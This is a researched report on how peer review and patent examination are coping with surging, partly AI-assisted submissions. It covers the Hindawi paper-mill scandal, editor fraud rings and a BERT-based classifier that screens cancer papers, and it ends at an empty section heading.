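# Can peer review and patent examination survive mass AI-generated submissions?

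## How papers and patent applications are judged, and how fast submissions are growing

In peer review, other experts, usually unpaid, judge a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. In patent examination, a salaried government official compares an application with what the public already knew and decides whether to grant the applicant a temporary monopoly on an invention. Scientists, doctors, companies and courts rely on the results of both, mostly without redoing the work.

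Peer review and patent examination developed when writing a paper or a patent application took weeks or months of skilled work. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft either in days or hours, but an expert must still read each submission. Whether journals and patent offices can cope depends largely on how many expert hours they can find and how they use them.

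### One manuscript

A manuscript's first reader often knows little about its subject. At *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, a managing editor first checks for plagiarism and other disqualifying faults. A deputy editor, who is a generalist within the subfield, then decides whether the paper deserves review, and a senior editor closer to the topic makes the same decision again. Either can reject the paper without review, which is called desk rejection. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who are members of the journal's AI task force, describe this process in *More Versus Better*. By their count, editors desk-rejected just under half of the 4,715 new manuscripts that arrived between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early 2026.

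For the rest, the senior editor asks people who have published on the subject for a report. Many decline or never answer, so the editor asks others. Each reviewer who agrees sends comments and a recommendation, and the editor weighs them and decides. The editor rarely accepts a manuscript outright at this point. The usual good outcome is an invitation to revise and resubmit, which 485 of the 4,715 manuscripts received.

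Screening software can detect text that overlaps with earlier publications and images that appear twice. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) lists plagiarism scans, image forensics and identity checks as standard practice at leading journals. (Silverchair owns ScholarOne, a submission system used by many journals.) Passing these checks does not show that a paper's findings are true. Reviewers can judge whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow and whether the paper overlooks earlier work. But they work from the manuscript, seldom rerun the analysis and almost never repeat the experiment, so competent fabrication tends to get past them. Many may not regard catching it as their job. In Silverchair's poll, only 3% of reviewers named integrity checks as their main difficulty, yet 51% chose automated integrity checks as the change that would help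 them most. Silverchair suggests that reviewers leave such matters to editors.

Most journals charge nothing for a submission. Publishers cover the cost of screening with subscriptions or fees for accepted open-access papers, so revenue from published papers also pays for screening rejected ones. Vines (2025), in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing-industry blog, assumed costs of $20 for each desk rejection, $100 for each rejection after review and $250 for each acceptance. Over an estimated 15 million submissions a year, that comes to about $1.5 billion. The per-paper costs are guesses, which Vines suspects are too low. They cover office work and software but not reviewers' time, which is almost always unpaid. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing.

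When a journal wrongly accepts a paper, other researchers cite it and build on it, and in medicine its numbers can end up in the pooled analyses behind treatment advice. The journal can retract the paper by issuing a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on it, but this often happens years late. A wrong rejection usually does less damage, because the authors can send the paper to another journal, where it counts as a new submission.

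### One patent application

An engineer who wants to patent a self-locking hinge for folding bicycles files a description, drawings and a set of claims, usually through a patent attorney. The claims are numbered sentences that define what nobody else may make or sell without permission. In the United States, applicants pay for filing, search and examination at the outset, but those fees do not cover the cost of the work. The Patent and Trademark Office makes up the difference from the fees that successful applicants pay to receive their patents and keep them in force. Journals similarly use income from accepted papers to cover the cost of screening rejected ones.

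The patent office checks the paperwork, classifies the invention and assigns it to an examiner who specialises in that technology. Unlike a journal editor, an examiner cannot reject an application because it seems uninteresting. Once the applicant has filed a complete application and paid, the office must examine it, so extra applications lengthen the queue. Offices measure the queue by unexamined inventory, the number of applications waiting for a first decision, and first action pendency, the average wait for that decision.

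When the hinge application reaches an examiner, the examiner searches the prior art, meaning everything that was public before the filing. Suppose the search finds an old patent on a self-locking ladder hinge and a catalogue picture of a folding bicycle. Neither shows the whole invention, so the hinge is new, but a competent designer would have thought of combining the two, so the claim fails as obvious. The examiner also checks whether the description would let such a designer build the hinge. The examiner's first written decision, called the first office action, covers all these findings and in most cases rejects at least some claims. The engineer can argue back, or narrow the claim to a particular shape of latch that neither document shows, provided the original filing described that latch. The examiner then allows the claims or rejects them again, in which case the applicant can pay for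 another round of examination or appeal.

A patent search that finds no earlier version of an invention shows only that one examiner did not find one in a limited number of hours. The examiner may miss an unindexed thesis or a foreign-language manual, and cannot see some of the newest competing work because offices normally publish applications only 18 months after the first filing. Examiners also don't build the invention, so a device that does not work can get a patent if its description is plausible enough.

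A bad patent is harder to ignore than a bad paper because it is a legal right that can last 20 years from filing. A competitor must buy a licence, design around the claim or pay to have it struck down. American courts presume that a patent is valid, so the challenger must prove otherwise. Published applications also add to the prior art that later examiners have to search, even if they never lead to a patent.

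### How fast submissions are growing

Elsevier, which publishes about 3,000 journals, received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, compares that rise of about 20% with the 4–6% annual growth in scientific publication over much of the twentieth century. Elsevier published 795,000 of the 2025 submissions, or about 19%, according to its *Advancing human progress together*. Springer Nature's submissions grew faster, by more than 30% to 3.1 million, according to *Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026), and the company published 539,000 research articles. Submissions to MDPI, an open-access publisher with 500 titles, grew more slowly, by 12% to more than 669,000, according to Research Information's *MDPI reports 12 per cent rise in submissions in 2025 annual results*.

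RELX, Elsevier's parent company, reported in *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) that submissions rose by over 20% in the first half of the year, while published articles rose 7%. Erik Engstrom, the chief executive, attributed the rise in submissions to more researchers, more research spending and productivity tools. He expected growth to settle in the low double digits, up from the high single digits in the past.

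On ScholarOne, journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. In *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), Dahl, who manages the platform, found that submissions rose most steeply at the smallest journals. They grew 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Some of that gap is probably a statistical artefact, since journals selected for a quiet year tend to have a busier one next. Still, small journals have part-time editors and little office support, so even a modest real increase is hard for them to handle. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections (rejections without peer review) across the platform grew 72%, while all decisions grew 43%.

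These figures count submissions, so a paper counts four times if three journals reject it before a fourth accepts it. Some of the growth may therefore come from researchers resubmitting the same manuscripts more often as editors reject more of them.

### Finding reviewers

Reviewers accepted 43% of the invitations that journals sent through ScholarOne in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The figures come from Silverchair's 2026 report, summarised in NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026).

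Suppose 1,000 manuscripts pass initial editorial screening and an editor wants three reports on each. To get those 3,000 reports, editors must send about 6,980 invitations if reviewers accept 43% of them, and about 13,640 if reviewers accept 22%. Both totals are too low, because some reviewers accept and never deliver. If the number of manuscripts then rises by a third, as ScholarOne's submissions did, and the same share passes screening, the total at 22% acceptance reaches about 18,100, or 2.6 times the original 6,980. Silverchair's own summary of the 2026 report puts the delay from people who refuse or never reply at 407 days per 100 invitations. For 13,640 invitations, that is about 55 days per manuscript, though editors shorten the real delay by inviting several people at once.

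Researchers on ScholarOne accept about as many reviews as they did in 2018, or slightly more. Invitations have more than doubled since then, but the share accepted has halved. The platform's pool of reviewers grew 54% over the same period, so the average member now accepts about a third fewer reviews. Silverchair attributes part of the problem to poor targeting, because the methods editors use most to find reviewers work worst, and people who already have a relationship with the journal accept most often.

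The strain also began before language models. According to Chemistry World's coverage of Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), journals sent 1.9 invitations per completed review in 2013 and 2.4 in 2017, and were forecast to send 3.6 by 2025. The figure is now 4.5. Individual journals can do far worse. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* records 2,113 requests for 100 articles. Of those invited, 58% did not reply and 29% declined.

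### What language models changed

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on output. It covers 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted publicly without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They come from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and humanities). To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and measured how the word frequencies changed. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first abstract that resembled the rewritten ones. They then compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI, leaving out core AI research.

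Researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv. They were smaller for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, at 23.7% on arXiv and 46.2% on SSRN. This fits with the models saving the most time for people writing in a second language.

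The study acknowledges that it does not establish cause. A researcher who happens to write many papers in one year has more chances to be flagged by the detector, so a burst of output can produce the apparent adoption date instead of resulting from adoption. The data also stop in mid-2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

Their second finding bears more directly on the desk check. Editors who have to screen 50 manuscripts in an afternoon use shortcuts, and polished prose has long been one of them. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract, using a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared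 in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning meeting. Those scores don't depend on publication by a fixed date, which is a crude measure of quality.

Gartenberg and colleagues had data on the papers a journal rejected, which preprint data don't show. They ran the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions to *Organization Science*, from January 2021 to February 2026, through Pangram, software that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. Submissions were 42% higher in the two years from January 2024 than in the roughly two years ending in November 2023. The earlier period includes a year after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison may understate the change. The task force attributes nearly all of the growth to AI-written text. However, submissions with little or no AI text fell over the same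 period, so some of the AI-assisted papers must come from authors who would have submitted anyway.

Editorial outcomes for the manuscripts that arrived after ChatGPT's release differed sharply by score:

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
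| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably did not know which papers were heavily AI-written, but they thought those papers were worse. When the task force compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and rejection disappeared. Heavy AI use seems to be more common among authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway, and there is little sign that it causes good papers to be rejected.

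The two studies disagree on how much dense prose was worth to begin with. Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a traditional sign of merit, but at *Organization Science* more readable abstracts did slightly better in the editors' initial screening. Both studies find that AI makes prose denser and that the papers with the most of it fare badly.

Desk screening kept working at *Organization Science*, but the journal needed more editors. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, all of them volunteers, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Reviewers also use AI, and over 30% of the journal's reports now show some AI text. Reports written with AI focus more on theory and less on data than other reports on the same manuscript. They had no measurable effect on rejections, perhaps because editors give them less weight.

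### Three different floods

A "flood of submissions" can mean genuine but trivial work, good work in large amounts, or fraud. Each needs a different response, but growth figures don't show which kind is increasing. Dahl says the ScholarOne surge fits both expanding research communities and low-effort papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them.

A trivial paper honestly reports a correct result that is hardly worth knowing, using real data and standard statistics. A reviewer can recognize this only after spending time the paper did not deserve, and some large journals, such as PLOS ONE, judge methods but not importance, so they have little ground for rejecting it. Career incentives contribute to the growth in such papers. Gartenberg and colleagues identified business schools whose output in prestigious journals had risen most after a ranking based on such publications appeared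 in 2005, and matched each with a school that had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded more to the ranking increased their submissions more, and the extra papers contained AI text. Patent law does exclude trivial inventions through the obviousness test, but an examiner has to search the prior art and write out reasons before using it.

Large numbers of good submissions are hard to handle because no filter should reject them. Some of the extra output that Kusumegi and colleagues measured is presumably sound research by people who had been slowed down by having to write in English. A journal that rejected papers for containing AI text would hurt those researchers first. This growth calls for more hours of competent checking, or faster ways to check.

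Fraud covers invented data, purchased authorship and rigged reviews. Better reviewing of single papers does little against it, since a convincing fake looks like an ordinary study. It is easier to detect by looking for patterns across many manuscripts, such as recycled images or the same suspicious reviewers, and by checking whether the authors and their data exist. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers and places on their author lists, were selling in bulk well before ChatGPT. Dahl points out that hiring a mill means finding a vendor, paying and knowing that this is cheating, whereas drafting with a chatbot feels to most people like getting help with the writing.

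## Hindawi and the paper mills

In January 2021 Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, paid $298 million for Hindawi, an open-access publisher with about 200 journals. Paper mills were already placing fabricated articles in those journals, and they placed thousands more over the next two years. Wiley has since retracted more than 11,000 Hindawi papers, most of them published before ChatGPT's release. The clean-up produced an unusually full record of how mills get past peer review.

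### How the papers got in

Hindawi made its money from fees that authors paid for each published article. According to *Trouble at paper mill*, a critical account from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, the company attracted those authors with flattering emails, fast publication and special issues. A special issue is a themed collection that a guest editor assembles outside the journal's regular editorial board. The guest editor finds reviewers and recommends or decides which papers to accept, so a mill that controls the guest editor largely controls that choice.

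Some guest editors worked with the mills, and others may simply have been careless. There were also impostors. A professor used a former student's name and email account to edit special issues of two journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi shuttering four journals overrun by paper mills*. (Retraction Watch is a news site that tracks retractions.)

Hindawi began investigating in April 2022, after the chief editor of one journal raised concerns about papers in a special issue. Its staff built dashboards that showed reviewer activity across all its journals, and found the same people active in many of them. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) lists the warning signs, which included identical passages in some reviews, a few people writing a great many reports, and reports that arrived implausibly fast. Hindawi suspected that rings of editors and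 reviewers had helped manuscripts through peer review, and thought some of the manuscripts came from paper mills.

In September 2022 Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. It selected them based on reviewer activity alone, so the investigators did not have to prove that each study was fake.

An honest reviewer would have rejected many of the papers. Elisabeth Bik, who looks for manipulated images in published research, described several in Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi's mass retraction of "Special Issues" papers* (2023). One described a treatment for acne of the lower leg in patients aged 40 to 79 and cited a study of foam rolling beside its healing results. Another concerned newborns admitted to "XXX Hospital", although Bik says the letters may be left over from an anonymised review copy. A paper in the *Journal of Nanomaterials* about choosing snow-melting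 agents never used the word "nano".

### What it cost Wiley

Wiley stopped publishing Hindawi special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023 and lost $9 million in revenue. In March 2023 Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from its literature database, Web of Science. Those journals had published half of Hindawi's 2022 articles, according to George Washington University. This removal, called deindexing, hurts a journal badly because many universities give researchers credit only for papers in indexed journals.

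Bik counted 3,936 Hindawi retractions between January and August 2023, compared with an average of 26 a year from 2009 to 2019. By December the year's total had passed 8,000, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley estimated the lost revenue for that financial year at $35–40 million, about an eighth of what it had paid for Hindawi, and decided to drop the Hindawi name.

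Wiley closed four of the worst-affected journals in 2023. RedState, a conservative American news site, reported in *Academic Publisher Retracts Over 11,300 Papers and Shuts 19 Journals* (2024) that Wiley was closing 19 journals and had retracted more than 11,300 papers. These closures are separate from Clarivate's removal of 19 titles. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports that Hindawi's retractions had reached 11,486 by February 2026, or 3.2% of everything it had published since 1997.

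To work at this scale, Hindawi attached the same notice to thousands of papers, stating that each showed at least one of six signs of manipulation, including irrelevant citations and rigged review. Hindawi did not specify which signs each paper showed or investigate whether the authors knew. A researcher who had submitted genuine work to a corrupt special issue could therefore receive the same notice as someone who had bought a paper.

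### Wiley's account and its critics'

Wiley says it uncovered, reported and cleaned up an organised attack. Jay Flynn, who ran its research division, described the response in a statement quoted by UKSG (2023), a British association of librarians and publishers. Wiley had warned other publishers about the people involved, tightened checks throughout its publishing process, added AI-based screening and begun retracting another 1,200 or so papers. Oppenlaender's analysis gives this account some support, treating Hindawi as a publisher that found a systemic problem and acted on it, whereas a publisher that never looked would have fewer retractions.

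James Heathers, a research-integrity critic who blogs as jamesclaims, argues in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that Wiley should have known much sooner. In December 2019 an article described how special-issue fraud worked. A year later the *Journal of Nanoparticle Research* reported that impostors had organised a fake special issue there. By August 2022, when Heathers says Wiley noticed the problem, readers had left more than 2,000 comments on Hindawi papers on PubPeer, a website where researchers criticise published work. Wiley and Hindawi did not routinely read PubPeer and investigated a comment only if someone brought it to them.

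Some of the evidence was on the first page of the papers. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford professor, used the dates printed on each article in a 2022 special issue of *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* to calculate that authors had submitted their revised version, on average, about 20 days after the original. In that time an editor would have had to find reviewers and wait for their reports, and the authors would have had to respond. Nick Wise, another volunteer investigator, found that 51 of the 62 papers in a special issue had contact addresses from one university to which none of those authors belonged. Many of the addresses were nearly consecutive.

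Volunteers had identified almost 6,000 suspect Hindawi papers from 2021 and 2022, according to For Better Science (2023), a blog that often attacks publishers. The blog complained that Wiley had retracted only 511 and had not credited the volunteers. Hindawi's later notices do thank outside researchers. About two years after the first announcement, Heathers was still finding nonsense papers in the archive just by searching for odd phrases.

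Hindawi was investigating by April 2022, four months earlier than Heathers says, though still 15 months after Wiley bought the company. In *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*, he also claims, on weaker evidence, that shareholders extracted $3.7 million from Wiley over the purchase. The footnote he relies on mentions a legal dispute about the "consideration", or price, of an earlier acquisition but does not name Hindawi. A dispute with a seller would fit that wording at least as well.

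The critics have the better case on the main question. Hindawi did not need confidential records to notice impossible dates, strings of email addresses or snow-melting agents in a journal about nanomaterials. Outsiders could not have exposed the rings as Hindawi did, though, because only Hindawi could see who had reviewed which manuscripts.

The publisher had little financial reason to look for fake papers. Authors who buy papers from a mill also pay the publisher's fee, so fake papers bring in money in the short term. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster*, Wise says publishers don't treat growth as a warning sign because they want it. Some journals at other companies had increased their output a hundredfold in four years.

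### Editors for sale

One badly supervised publisher could be an exception. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar patterns across the literature. It began with PLOS ONE, which names the editor who accepted each article and lets researchers download the records in bulk.

For each of the journal's 18,329 editors, the team calculated how many later-retracted papers the editor would have accepted by chance, allowing for the number of papers each editor handled and for differences in retraction rates from year to year. An editor who accepted 50 papers from a period in which the journal later retracted one in 400 would be expected to have accepted 0.125 retracted papers, and the chance of five or more is about one in five million. After correcting for the thousands of editors it had tested, the team flagged 22 for accepting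 too many papers that PLOS ONE later retracted and 33 for accepting too many that readers had criticised on PubPeer. The two groups overlapped, and the total came to 45 after adding a few people whose own submissions went to flagged editors unusually often.

Those 45 made up 0.25% of the editors. They handled 1.3% of the articles but 30.2% of the 702 that PLOS ONE retracted. By those figures, the journal retracted about one in 17 of the papers they accepted, compared with about one in 560 of those accepted by other editors. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. Members of one group, based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted.

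Some of this concentration comes from the method, because the team chose most of the editors for their high retraction or complaint rates. PLOS ONE may also have found more bad papers by following up the editors it already suspected. Neither point explains why editors in different countries kept handling one another's submissions. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch in *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025) that the publisher has since tightened its screening and that the problem affects the whole industry. Hoch also noted that the researchers could study PLOS because it publishes its editors' names. Most journals do not, so outsiders cannot run the same test on them.

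At the ten Hindawi journals with the most problem papers, Richardson and colleagues flagged 53 editors over later retractions of papers they had handled, six of them at more than one journal. They also tested conferences run by IEEE, the engineering society, and found seven annual series in which unusually many papers contained odd machine-made paraphrases every year the series ran.

Brokers in the trade place papers in journals, and some pay editors. According to George Washington University's summary, an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch found payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors.

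Brokers can promise publication only while they have journals to offer. The Academic Research and Development Association, or ARDA, advertises conferences, thesis writing and guaranteed publication in named journals. Using archived copies of its website, Richardson and colleagues found 188 different journals listed since 2018. The list grew from 14 titles in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. The literature database Scopus covered 39 of the listed journals in 2020 and later removed 13 of them, or 33%, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. In May 2021, ARDA replaced a group of the removed journals on its list with others.

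Deindexing therefore removes some of the journals where a broker can place papers, but the broker can find others. Web of Science and Scopus each remove about a hundred journals a year, while suspected mill papers appear in roughly ten times as many. An investigator may also be able to spot a captured journal from its contents. For example, the team found an article about roasting hazelnuts in an HIV/AIDS care journal on ARDA's list.

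### Papers made in batches

Reused images show how mills produce papers. The team gathered PubPeer reports of the same image appearing in more than one article and linked the articles that shared one. After it excluded clusters of fewer than 30 articles, 2,213 articles remained, joined by 4,188 links in 20 separate clusters. The largest cluster had 622 articles. If two articles present the same image as the result of different experiments, at least one is wrong, yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213.

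Within each cluster, closely connected papers tended to appear at about the same time and from the same publishers. Researchers copying images independently would be more likely to produce a scattered pattern. The clustering fits a mill that draws on one bank of images and sends batches of papers to journals where it has help. The study does not establish how many of these groups were commercial mills and how many were circles of colleagues doing each other favours.

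Many paper-mill customers face pressure to publish even though research is a small part of their jobs. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China, in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them or writing papers for others. Oppenlaender found that, at the ten publishers he studied, authors in China had a share of retractions about four times their share of publications. In *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Sami quotes Retraction Watch co-founder Ivan Oransky, who describes the trade as organised crime that serves people whose careers depend on publication counts.

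Most paper mill customers may buy only once. Oppenlaender found that about 89% of the authors on retracted papers appeared on just one. Honest mistakes would produce single retractions too, but if many of these authors were one-time buyers, banning them would do little to stop the mills, and removing an editor who accepts dozens of fake papers should do more.

### How fast is the fraud growing?

Richardson and colleagues also compiled a list of 32,786 suspected mill papers from collections put together by experts. They plotted the number by year of publication on a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the slope of that line. They did the same for retracted papers, papers with PubPeer comments and the whole literature. The two right-hand columns below give growth rates calculated from their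 doubling times.

| Papers | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper mill products | 1.5 years | 59% | about 100-fold |
| Retracted | 3.3 years | 23% | about 8-fold |
| With PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% | about 7-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 5% | 1.6-fold |

Only 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that the team could match to a large publication database had been retracted. If the trends continued, only about 25% would ever be retracted, because the number of suspected mill papers was growing faster than the number of retractions.

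The researchers acknowledge that some of the growth may come from better detection. Investigators have been looking harder, and large-scale fraud may have gone uncounted for a long time. Detection methods could also distort the trend. For example, some papers are suspected because they contain "tortured phrases", which appear when software swaps words to get copied text past a plagiarism check, turning "breast cancer" into "bosom peril". If existing mills began using such software in the late 2010s, the count would rise sharply even if the number of fakes did not.

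However, experts think investigators have missed the great majority of mill papers, so the list is probably far too short. The 1.5-year doubling time is best read as the growth rate of known suspects. The retraction rate is more reliable because it concerns papers that specialists have already identified as suspicious.

### Retractions since 2023

Journals retracted a record of more than 10,000 papers in 2023, largely because of Hindawi. A personal blog post from January 2026, *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (prabhakarpk, 2026), counted 4,544 retractions for 2025 in the Retraction Watch database. Later additions to the database may raise that total.

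The size of the database is a poor guide to the yearly rate of retractions. It held more than 55,000 retractions in February 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025), and more than 58,000 by April. Adding about 3,000 in two months is much faster than 4,544 a year, so the staff were presumably also adding older cases.

Journals now retract papers in bulk. Richardson and colleagues found that most 2023 retractions came in batches of more than ten, for the first time since IEEE withdrew thousands of conference papers around 2010. One Sage journal has passed 1,500 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*. Retractions at Elsevier's *Heliyon* rose from 24 in 2024 to 620 in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual report* of RetractBASE, a Spanish database.

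Journals kept retracting papers in large batches in 2026. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that *Science of the Total Environment*, another Elsevier journal, had retracted 165 by September, mostly over suspicious changes to author lists or editors' conflicts of interest. *Ceramics International* had retracted 56 by August, according to Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026). *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal that Clarivate had removed from Web of Science in May 2025, retracted 119 in October alone, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

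*Science of the Total Environment* also lost its place in Web of Science before this year's retractions. Lumb (2024) suggests in *Correcting the record* that publishers may be slow to act partly because they fear retractions will lead to deindexing. If so, the penalty meant to protect readers also discourages journals from telling them which papers are bad. Lumb co-founded Signals, which sells tools for finding suspect papers, and so has an interest in publishers looking harder for them.

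Rigged peer review has become the leading reason for retraction. MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* sorts the 2025 cases by main fault and attributes 43% to compromised peer review or paper mills, 23% to citation abuse and 15% to manipulated images or data. MDPI, which has retractions of its own, notes that many notices are vague and that one paper often has several faults. Oppenlaender found concerns about peer review in 22.7% of retractions since 1997, but the figures are not directly comparable because he counted every reason given for each retraction.

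The time from publication to retraction varies widely by publisher:

| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 days |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 days |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 days |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 days |
| Wiley, excluding Hindawi | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 days |
| PLOS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 days |

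These are Oppenlaender's figures, up to February 2026. They cover only papers that publishers retracted, so a long delay can mean either slow investigation or a late effort to clean up old papers. A low retraction rate can reflect good screening or a reluctance to act. In November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported that retractions of old papers were rising, and the following week's edition included an academy's call for faster retractions. Hindawi's 480-day delay was shorter than at most large publishers, but it still gave other researchers more than a year to cite a fake paper.

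### Why better text was not needed

The mills did use software to write. In *Tackling paper mills and bogus research*, Springer Nature reports clear signs of machine-generated text in many papers from compromised special issues. It believes that mills combined such text with fake or compromised guest editors and reviewers to get more papers accepted. The text was often poor, but at Hindawi it did not have to be good, because a cooperative editor or a ring of reviewers could get a paper accepted anyway. Requiring a third reviewer would have helped little if the same editor chose all three.

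Language models mainly change what happens at journals with honest editors. A fluent fake has a better chance there, and it lacks the garbled phrases that led volunteers to many of the Hindawi papers. Lumb expects mills to adapt quickly to any check on text or images by using generative AI, and recommends looking at citation networks and other records around a paper, which are harder to fake. Signals sells that kind of analysis, but reviewer activity, dates and email addresses did expose many of the Hindawi papers. Better writing does not hide those signs, whereas software that classifies papers by their wording must keep up with changes in mill text.

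## Screening cancer research for paper mill products

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained software on the titles and abstracts of known mill papers and used it to screen nearly the whole cancer literature from 1999 to 2024 (2.6 million papers). It flagged almost one in ten as similar in wording to mill papers. An earlier estimate put mill products at about 3% of papers in biology and medicine. The team expected a higher share in cancer research, where pressure to publish is strong, some laboratory data are easy to fake and qualified reviewers are scarce.

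### How the classifier works

The mill papers came from the Retraction Watch database, whose staff tag a retraction as "paper mill" based on their reading of the publisher's notice. The team found 2,202 tagged cancer papers that still had their original abstracts. Since nobody can certify that a paper is genuine, the team chose 2,202 comparison papers from sources where mills seemed rare. About a third came from four prestigious journals, *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*, and another third from institutions in Sweden, Finland and Norway. The rest were 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 papers from Chinese institutions in the same four journals. The team dropped any paper that had drawn complaints on PubPeer.

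The classifier uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and some abstracts are longer, so the team split the abstracts into sentences. For training, the team labeled every sentence from a mill paper as a mill sentence, even if it was harmless. To score a new paper, the software estimates the probability that each sentence came from a mill and averages the results. An abstract whose five sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.6. Averaging keeps a single stock phrase from getting a paper flagged, but it ignores whether the sentences fit together, and mill papers often lack coherence. Taking sentence order into account did not improve the results.

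The software flags a paper when its average exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more mill papers but also wrongly flags more genuine ones, casting suspicion on honest authors. To protect those authors, Scancar and colleagues chose a threshold that gives higher specificity (the share of genuine papers cleared) but lower sensitivity (the share of mill papers caught).

The researchers tested the software on two sets of papers it had not seen. The first was 551 papers held back from the training collection. The second combined 3,094 suspected mill papers with 3,100 new controls. The suspected papers came from lists that volunteer investigators had compiled after finding manipulated images.

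| Test | Mill papers caught | Genuine papers cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) | 91% |
| Image investigators' lists | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) | 93% |

The volunteers had picked papers by their images, yet the software was equally sensitive on their lists, which suggests that mill papers also resemble one another in wording. The software also flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found wrong DNA sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those errors. Some of the errors were probably honest mistakes, so a perfect classifier would not have flagged all 873 papers.

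### What it flagged

Across the cancer literature, the classifier flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 papers, or 9.87%. The share rose from about 1% a year in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, then dipped slightly after 2022. The team suggests the dip could be due to publishers' countermeasures, new mill templates written with AI, or PubMed's delay in listing recent papers. If mills did change their templates, fraud may have kept growing while the classifier missed more of it.

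Flags were most common in laboratory research and in work on stomach, bone and liver cancer, where they reached 20–22% of papers. They were below 2% in epidemiology. The *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences* had flags on 67% of its cancer papers. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley had flags on only about 10% of theirs, but these publishers account for more than 40% of all flagged papers because they publish so much.

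Prestigious journals also published flagged papers. For each year, the team took the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. The flagged share in this group was low in the early 2000s and reached 11.7% in 2022 (3,383 of 28,991 papers). Journals enter and leave the group as they gain or lose citations, so the increase does not show that any particular journal lowered its standards.

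### Would the error rates hold for ordinary papers?

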